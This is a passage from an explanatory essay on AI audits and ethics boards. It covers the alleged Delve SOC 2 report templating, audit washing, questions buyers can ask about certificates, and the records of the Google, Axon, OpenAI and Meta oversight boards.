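That alone proves little, because companies with similar security measures may use the same template to describe them. The identical test results are harder to explain. The leak included 259 "Type II" reports, in which the auditor has to test whether security measures worked over a period of time. In all 259, the auditor stated that it could not test certain measures because nothing had triggered them, as the client had reported no security incidents, made no significant changes to key staff roles and lost no customers. Even if each client independently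 had a 95% chance of making no such staff change, the chance that none of the 259 made one would be about two in a million. Some reports also contained the auditor's verdict before the client had filled in the description of its own company.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied that Delve conducted audits or issued reports. It said that Delve gives customers a draft, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the security measures and issue the final report. It described Delve's ready-made board minutes and policies as templates for customers to edit, and said that some overlap between reports was normal.

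The dispute largely depends on what the auditors did between the draft and the final report. Kaushik had told clients that the leaked links led to drafts, and a draft can contain placeholder text that an auditor later replaces. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors just signed the drafts. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' own test records could settle this. A placeholder that reads like a finished test result is a bad idea in any case, because even an honest auditor could easily leave it in.

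In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, offering free repeat audits, and halting any automation that touched the auditors' work. These changes fit poorly with Delve's earlier assurance that the auditors were established and independent, though they are not an admission of fraud. Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen data and started a smear campaign. If true, this bears on DeepDelver's motives but does not explain the 259 matching results.

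As of December 2026, the allegations remain unproven. The start-up investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several well-known clients, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to rival platforms. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a less established source, also mentions a class action.

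If DeepDelver's account is accurate, the model explains why such a report would be nearly worthless to a buyer. Delve first asked for $15,000, then dropped to $6,000 and added a second certification and a security test when the client threatened to go elsewhere. Staff said no Delve customer had ever failed an audit. With p close to 1 and F this low, almost any company that needed a SOC 2 report to win a sale would find one worth buying, however poor its security.

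DeepDelver also acknowledges that the client company knowingly adopted policies describing security measures it did not have, and kept quiet about this while trying to win customers. Some customers never looked at the report. Others asked for supporting documents, such as the results of a security test that had never happened, and the company lost several deals because it had nothing to show them.

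AICPA has since told the people who review accounting firms' work to look for reports that are too similar. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), which does not name Delve, explains that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where the risk seems high, reviewers may compare about five files from different partners, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. This is a sensible change, because a copied report can look good on its own. Few buyers can make the same comparison, since SOC 2 reports are usually confidential.

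### Audit washing

In a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu used the term "audit washing" for audits that give false assurance. As with greenwashing, a company takes credit for good behaviour without doing the work. This can happen unintentionally, since a manager who picks the cheapest auditor and never reads the report can produce the same result as one who sets out to mislead.

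A careless applicant will choose the most lenient auditor. If three firms issue the same certificate and pass careless applicants 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, buyers who treat the certificates as equal should assume that careless applicants pass 60% of the time. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly once factories no longer chose them. A company that sells an easy audit also has a reason to recommend auditors who rarely fail anyone. Delve's customers could choose their own auditor or one from its network, but according to DeepDelver, more than 99% of them had recently used one of two firms.

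When an audit covers only a company's safest product, the auditor can do honest work and the company can still advertise the result as if it covered everything, as Engler accused HireVue of doing. A stricter auditor doesn't solve this, because the fault lies outside what the auditor agreed to examine.

A certificate can be empty if the auditor checked that a policy exists but not that it works. For example, an employer may have a written rule that a person reviews every disputed rejection. The auditor reads the rule and marks the requirement as met without finding out that the reviewer has left the company. SOC 2 reports come in two types that differ in a similar way. A Type I report covers whether security measures are well designed on a particular date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over several months. A company with either type can truthfully say that it "has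 a SOC 2".

Published audits can be misleading as a group, even if each one is accurate, when firms withhold bad results. Suppose 100 employers have their hiring tools audited and 40 get bad results. If all 60 of the others publish but only four of the 40 do, about 6% of the published audits are bad, compared with 40% of all the audits. Something like this may have happened in New York, where auditors reported that some clients paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it.

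### Whether a weak audit is better than none

Supporters of modest audits can reply that even an easy audit is a useful first step. Preparing for one may require a company to list its AI systems, put someone in charge of each and begin keeping records. Auditors in New York saw clients do some of this for the first time. TRUSTe's statement that every certified site first had to change something also supports this argument, although rewording a privacy policy would have counted.

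The model supports the view that a weak audit is better than none up to a point, since a lenient audit still rewards cheap repairs. But a weak certificate can do harm if it stops buyers from asking their own questions or lets a careless vendor undercut a careful one. The Gujarat trial doesn't settle the question because it compared weak audits with better ones and had no group of unaudited factories.

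A certifier with more applicants than it can handle could test whether its audits and certificates are useful. If 200 vendors apply and it can audit only 100 this year, it could choose the 100 at random. A year later, an outside team could compare the two groups on something that matters to customers, such as how many qualified applicants each hiring tool wrongly rejects. If the audited vendors do better, the audit has improved their work. The team should also show the certificates to some buyers, give others no information, and see which group chooses better vendors. If the audit helps vendors improve but the certificate leads buyers to choose badly, the certifier should keep the audit and drop the certificate. Vendors would still learn from the audit, though fewer would probably pay for it.

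### Questions for a buyer

A buyer's time is probably best spent asking to see one of the documents behind a certificate. Some of DeepDelver's potential customers did this and discovered what others missed when they just filed the report. As the Journal of Accountancy podcast *The Risks of Quick‑Turn SOC Engagements and What CPAs Should Know* points out, a SOC 2 report is not a certification, so a buyer has to read it to find out what the auditor concluded.

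| Question | The failure behind it | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the audit cover the product, version and settings I am buying? | HireVue's advertising of a narrow audit | "It covers a representative use case" |
| Do the criteria cover the harm I am worried about? | TRUSTe seals on sites that sent junk mail or spyware | "It is a general mark of trust" |
| Who chose the auditor, and did an earlier one reach a different conclusion? | Gujarat's factories, which chose and paid lenient auditors | "Our software provider arranged it" |
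| How many applicants failed last year, and how many certificates did the certifier withdraw? | TRUSTe's two revocations in ten years | "Nobody has ever failed" |
| Did the auditor design and run its own tests? | The matching results in Delve's draft reports | "The platform generates the tests" |
| Did the auditor check what staff do, and over what period? | Policies describing security measures that a Delve client did not have | "The auditor reviewed our policies" |
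| Which audits have you had done but not published? | Employers in New York that kept their bias audits private | "We only share final certificates" |
| What happened after the last complaint about a certified firm? | 3,416 complaints to TRUSTe that led to no required changes | "We have never needed to act on one" |
| May I see one of the documents the auditor relied on? | The security test that DeepDelver's company could not produce | "The certificate should be enough" |

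## What ethics boards can and cannot do

Suppose the software that ranks job applicants keeps learning from its customers' decisions. When an employer buys it, half of the people it ranks highly have a university degree, and a year later 60% do. An auditor can measure this drift and compare it with the vendor's limit, but somebody has to choose that limit, and no law specifies how far a model may drift before the vendor should withdraw it. Another employer may want to use the software to choose whom to dismiss. If the law allows that, no audit criterion determines whether the vendor should accept the offer.

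Companies set up ethics boards to advise on ethical choices. On Pondering AI, Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity gave the examples of decisions about drift and about what counts as a serious incident, and argued that data scientists and developers are not trained to make them. *The Rise of the Ethics Committee* (Carrier, 2021) also points out that a design team has a conflict of interest when it assesses the risks of its own work.

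*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) uses "ethics board" to mean any collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. This could be a committee of employees or a panel of outside professors who meet twice a year. An ethics board in this sense differs from the independent board committee in the White House accord, whose job is to review compliance.

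| | Independent audit | Ethics board |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Did the company meet this requirement? | Should the company do this at all, and on what terms? |
| Criteria | Written requirements, settled before the work starts | The company's code of ethics and the members' own judgement |
| Evidence seen | Records, tests and interviews that the auditor selects, as far as its access allows | Mostly briefings that the company prepares |
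| Independence | The auditor should have no stake in the auditee, though the auditee often pays | Members are employees, or outsiders whom the company usually picks and pays |
| Publication | Often a report or a summary, sometimes with redactions | Usually nothing, unless the board's charter provides for reports |
| Power to bind | None of its own; a law, contract or certification scheme can attach consequences | Usually none; a contract can make some decisions binding |
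| When the company ignores it | The auditor can report a failure or withhold a certificate, and relying parties can act on that | Members can object, go public if their terms allow it, or resign |

The last row matters most to an outsider. Neither an auditor nor a board can usually stop a company from doing something, but customers who learn of a failed audit can buy from someone else. They cannot react to a board's advice if they never hear about it.

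### Designing a board

A company first has to decide what the board is for. Schuett and colleagues describe six possible jobs: advising the directors, overseeing model releases and publications, helping with risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles, and receiving reports from whistleblowers. These jobs need different people and very different amounts of time. A board that meets twice a year may be able to advise on strategy, but it could not review a new model every month.

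An ethics board inside the company gets information more easily because its members know whom to ask. But senior managers can disband it, and its members may fear for their careers if they oppose a profitable product. An external board can be a separate legal entity with a contract that the company must honour. Schuett and colleagues consider this a more credible commitment, and for that reason expect few companies to make it.

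Most existing ethics boards have 10 to 20 members. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee should often choose the first members and the board should then choose their successors, so that the company can't gradually fill it with friendly people. The company should also be unable to remove a member over a decision it dislikes. Well-known members may get more attention from directors, but a company can recruit celebrities mainly for the publicity.

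**Pay.** Axon, an American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, paid each member of its first ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. With two official meetings a year, that came to $15,000, plus travel. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about Facebook and Instagram posts, reportedly earn six-figure salaries for part-time work. Higher pay buys more of a member's time, but it also gives the member more to lose by annoying the company. Meta reduces this problem by paying several years of the board's funding into a trust in advance.

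A company can mislead its board without lying to it. Schuett and colleagues mention delaying information, overemphasising good news, and hiding an important point in a long document. They recommend that boards build relationships with a few trusted employees and check what managers tell them against other sources, such as internal auditors. A member who gives the board an hour or two a week doesn't have time to do this.

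An ethics board's rules for counting votes can decide a close case. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six, but if only seven attend and the rules count only those present, four are enough. The company must also decide whether the board's votes are binding. Schuett and colleagues think binding votes are very difficult, if not impossible, to arrange for a board inside the company. Even an external board with a binding contract cannot physically stop a product launch. The worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breach of contract, which it might accept if the product were valuable enough.

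An ethics board with sensible rules can still fail. ForHumanity, whose certification schemes call for an ethics committee, warns in its audit manual that one person can dominate a committee, that members can become an echo chamber when the company needs criticism, and that no committee is large enough to include every perspective. A small company may give the committee's duties to a single senior officer, but it must disclose that this increases the risk.

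Domination and groupthink are hard to spot from outside because both tend to produce unanimous votes, and so do good decisions. It would help if members wrote down their opinions before the discussion and the minutes included the best argument against the decision.

Carrier was harsher in 2021, calling the ethics committees of the time "window dressing". He said companies cobbled them together, usually with plenty of legal compliance staff and few people trained in ethics, had them apply standards the companies had written, and then concluded that they themselves were highly ethical. He blamed a lack of corporate commitment more than the committee members. Carrier was promoting ForHumanity's audits as the remedy, but the history of the best-known boards gives his criticism some support.

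### Google's council lasted nine days

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The council was to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions.

Employees objected almost at once to two members. They criticised Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, for her statements about transgender people and immigrants. The other member, Dyan Gibbens, ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, announced on Twitter that he would not serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

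Schuett and colleagues conclude that choosing the wrong first members can threaten a board's survival. A selection committee might have foreseen the protest at Google, but it would still have had to settle a disagreement over whether the council should reflect the range of public opinion, which in the United States includes many conservatives, or give priority to the people whom the technology is most likely to harm. Google's employees wanted the second, and Google had not said publicly which it was trying to do.

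### Axon's board, from face recognition to armed drones

Axon's board had a much better start. In its first report, in 2019, it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and the company agreed. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) quotes chief executive Rick Smith as saying Axon would not sell face matching on its cameras "at this time", "consistent with the board's recommendation".

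That was a decision not to sell a product, which is about the most an advisory board can expect to achieve. The *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022) also credits the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media and to support legislation on number plate readers.

In spring 2022, Axon asked its ethics board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would use the drones only where they might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. Since Axon was free to go ahead anyway, the board also specified what controls a responsible trial would need and began a public report on the proposal.

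Then, on 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced a far larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras that could stream live video. The board had warned for years against constant live surveillance. Its members learned of the plan shortly before the announcement and pleaded with the company to pull back.

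Nine of the board's 11 to 13 members (sources differ on its size) resigned on 6 June. They wrote that they had always understood their role to be "advisory only", and had seen Axon reject their advice before. But they could not accept that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them, for a plan they thought had "no realistic chance" of solving mass shootings.

MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that Smith told the Associated Press he wanted to start a public conversation about school safety. Barry Friedman, one of the nine who resigned, replied that any such drone was at least a couple of years away, so no emergency justified "jumping over the head of the board". Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* also reports Smith's complaint that the members left before Axon could address their technical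 questions. That complaint would be stronger if Axon had asked for those questions before the announcement.

Axon paused work on its Taser-armed drone within four days of announcing it. Later that year, it set up an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, with 11 members in the United States and seven in Britain, to comment on a limited number of products. According to Reilly's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, the company also bought a maker of military drones.

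Face recognition also returned on 2 December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of Axon body cameras with the feature (Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025)). The cameras capture the faces of people within about four feet of an officer, and a cloud service compares them with a police list of 6,341 people. A second list has 724 people with serious criminal warrants. According to Police1, about 50 officers would wear the cameras without being told of any matches, and staff would check the results for accuracy at the station. The police planned to delete images that matched nobody.

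Smith described the trial as early field research, not a product launch. Friedman, the board's former chair, told the Associated Press that the trial concerned him. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that Alberta's privacy commissioner said the police had not obtained the necessary approval.

The 2019 promise covered "current" technology and sales "at this time", so the trial does not strictly break it. Face recognition has improved since then, and keeping the matches from officers is a sensible precaution. But Smith had not specified in his statement how accurate the technology would need to become, or who would decide that it was ready. Most of the people who had given the original advice had left.

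### OpenAI's council and the adult mode

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The council had eight members, mainly from psychology, psychiatry and the study of how people use computers, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. They would advise on how ChatGPT affects users' mental health, but the company made clear that their role was limited, writing in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

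Some members had already helped OpenAI decide which of ChatGPT's parental controls to build first and how to word the message that tells parents their child may be in distress. This was useful work that few auditors could have done.

Hours after the council's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for verified adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotic conversations could make users emotionally dependent on the software, and that children would gain access. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming close bonds with ChatGPT. OpenAI had already told the council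 that it intended to go ahead.

Another problem with the plan was that OpenAI's age-estimation software had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate up to 12 million of them could have got past the age check.

OpenAI postponed the launch in early March and put the plan on hold indefinitely on 26 March. It is hard to know how much the council influenced these decisions. The AFP report *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times, mentions opposition from employees and investors, while The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) also mentions advisers. OpenAI said it first wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment. The council had similar concerns, so its advice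 may have had some effect, but investors' worries about the company's reputation could have caused the same delay without it.

The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### Meta's board can overrule the company

Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, can order Facebook or Instagram to restore or remove a post, and Meta has agreed to comply unless that would break the law. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board whose decisions were binding.

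Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, which funds a separate company that has contracts with the board's members. In 2023 the board had 22 members, on three-year terms that it could renew twice. Its annual budget was about $20 million, or roughly $900,000 per member, much of it for staff and running costs.

In May 2021, the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that it could not be open-ended, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook set the suspension at two years. It could have ignored the same criticism from an advisory board.

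The board's binding power covers individual posts. It can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies, but Meta only has to reply to those recommendations. In January 2025, Meta announced major changes to its rules on hateful content and their enforcement. The board later criticised the company for acting hastily and departing from its normal procedure. Although the board was independent and well funded, it had much the same problem as Axon's, since Meta could make its largest decisions without the board.

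Other AI companies would find it hard to copy Meta's arrangement for their products. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while a ruling against releasing a new model could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta's board also applies written rules about what people may post, so its work is more like a court's than like a decision about whether to arm a drone. A developer could still give its board a smaller binding power, such as the right to delay a release by 30 days while the directors consider the board's objections.

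### Should the Axon members have left quietly?

On Pondering AI, Carrier used Axon as an example of what an ethics board should not do. He argued that a company has the right to set its own moral framework within the law, and that board members have a duty to advise it on how a decision fits or would change that framework. In his view, Axon's board should have told Smith what armed drones would mean for employees and customers. If the company then went ahead, members who could not accept this should have left quietly, and could then have campaigned as much as they liked. ForHumanity similarly requires committee members to support the organisation's moral framework even where it differs from their own.

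Carrier gets several facts wrong. He says the entire board left, and he describes Axon as a surveillance drone company considering a move into weapons, although it was already well known for the Taser. More importantly, he says the members gave up instead of advising. In fact, they had voted on the narrower proposal, specified controls for it in case Axon disagreed, and urged the company not to announce the larger one. By Carrier's own standard, they had done nearly everything right until they published their reasons.

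But Carrier's argument for confidentiality doesn't depend on those facts. Managers will probably show a half-formed plan only to people they trust not to publicise it. If they expect board members to resign publicly, they may consult the board later, or about fewer things. Axon's second council comments on only a limited number of products, as we would expect if Carrier is right, though Axon may have had other reasons.

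But Axon bypassed its first board before any member had resigned, so trust between the company and the board had not guaranteed consultation. The board's work was also never fully confidential. It published reports, and the members who resigned wrote that informing the public, lawmakers and police departments had been one of the most valuable parts of the job.

The disagreement is about whom a board serves. Carrier assumes that it serves the company, and that laws, independent audits and consumers' own choices protect the public. The members who resigned thought that they also served the people whom the police would film or shock. They had pressed Axon to treat the community, not the police, as its ultimate customer.

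Carrier's division of labour leaves a gap in a case like this one. An auditor would have had no criterion for deciding whether to put armed drones in schools, a law might have taken years, and pupils cannot choose a different supplier of police equipment. The board was one of the few places where anyone could raise the children's interests early enough to affect the decision. If its members had left silently, the public would not have known that eight of the twelve had opposed even a small trial.

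A quiet departure can also mislead people, who may go on assuming that the experts approve. OpenAI's page on its council, for example, lists six of the original eight members, leaving out Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski. There may be an ordinary explanation, but the page doesn't give one.

The drone project stopped within days of the resignations. Wide public criticism of the plan also contributed, but the loss of nine experts at once surely made it harder to continue. By resigning, the members lost their access to the company, so when Axon returned to face recognition in 2025, Friedman could object only as an outside critic. A member can resign only once, and the company can revive the idea later.

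One of the nine was Miles Brundage, who later founded AVERI.

A company and its board could avoid much of this dispute by agreeing at the start on what members may disclose. Members would keep unannounced plans and technical details secret. If the company overrode a formal vote or failed to consult the board where it had promised to, members could publish the vote and their reasons after, say, 14 days. The delay would give a chief executive time to answer technical questions, which Smith said he had wanted, and the public would still learn of a serious disagreement.

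### What a board cannot find out

Even a board with binding powers depends on what the company shows it. Facebook had told the Oversight Board that its "cross-check" programme, which gave some users' posts extra review, affected only a small number of decisions. The board had a large budget and a contract, but it learned the programme's scale from the Wall Street Journal, which revealed in September 2021 that cross-check covered millions of users. The board said the following month that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

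An auditor can run into the same obstacle, but it can test a sample itself and report any refusal of access. Most boards have no routine for doing either. OpenAI's council could warn that children would get around an age check, but measurements were needed to show that the software misclassified 12% of them. If the company had said the figure was 1%, the council would have had little means of checking.

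Companies can also dissolve ethics boards easily. Google dissolved its ethics council after nine days, and no law requires it to have another. A company can replace its auditor too, as X did, but where the law requires an audit, it has to hire a new one.

The existence of an ethics board gives customers very weak evidence about a product. It shows that the company has asked some people for advice, but usually only insiders can tell whether the advice was good and whether the company took it.

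### Using a board and an audit together

A board can be most useful before there is a product to audit. Members of Axon's ethics board wrote that they saw what police technology companies were "thinking about producing in the future". Changing course at that stage may take a company a few weeks, whereas an auditor who arrives at launch may find a flaw in a product that already has customers. A board is also fairly cheap. If all 12 people who voted on Axon's drone trial had attended both yearly meetings, their pay would have totaled $180,000, not counting travel and staff support.

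Board members can also object to something that breaks no rule. Raising such objections is their job, provided they can explain them. An auditor, by contrast, would be doing a bad job if they marked a product down because it seemed wrong, with no criterion to support that judgment.

Some of a board's decisions can become audit criteria. Suppose 50 police officers wear body cameras with face recognition. Each camera captures 100 faces a day, and the software wrongly matches one face in 1,000 with someone on a police watchlist, which makes five false matches a day. An auditor can measure this rate and check whether it is higher for Black people than for white people. The board has to decide whether it is acceptable for officers to stop five innocent people a day, and whether the police should scan passers-by at all. If it decides that one false match a day is tolerable, the auditor can test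 whether the software makes no more than one per 5,000 faces.

The board should choose that limit before it sees the results, or the company may press it to pick one that the product already meets. Even if the software later passes, the board might advise against selling it, since accuracy was only one of its concerns. In 2019, Axon could have published such a limit and asked an outside auditor to test the software against it before any trial.

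The auditor's findings should also go directly to the board, without managers summarising them first. Schuett and colleagues suggest a board could commission an audit itself, but doubt this would add much, because a company open to an audit would simply order one. The Gujarat trial suggests they underestimate the value of having someone other than the managers choose the auditor. An ethics board is not fully independent of the company, but its members are less likely than a product manager to have a bonus that depends on the result. The board should not carry out the audit itself, though, because it would be checking a limit it had helped to set.

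An auditor can also examine the board. Carrier argued in 2021 that outside audits would force companies to take their own ethics committees seriously. Under ForHumanity's rules, the auditor looks for minutes of the debate, a written assessment of the arguments on each side, a record of how much risk the company accepted, and proof that it carried out the decision. This evidence doesn't show that the decision was right, but requiring it makes it harder for a company to keep a committee that never meets, or to write up the reasons a year later.

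The auditor could also publish a count of how the company responded to its board's recommendations, even if the advice stays confidential. Of 20 recommendations in a year, for example, the company might have followed 14, rejected four with reasons and left two unanswered. A company can look good on this count by following many small recommendations while ignoring the most important one. The auditor should therefore also list any major product that the company announced without consulting the board, as Axon did with one product.
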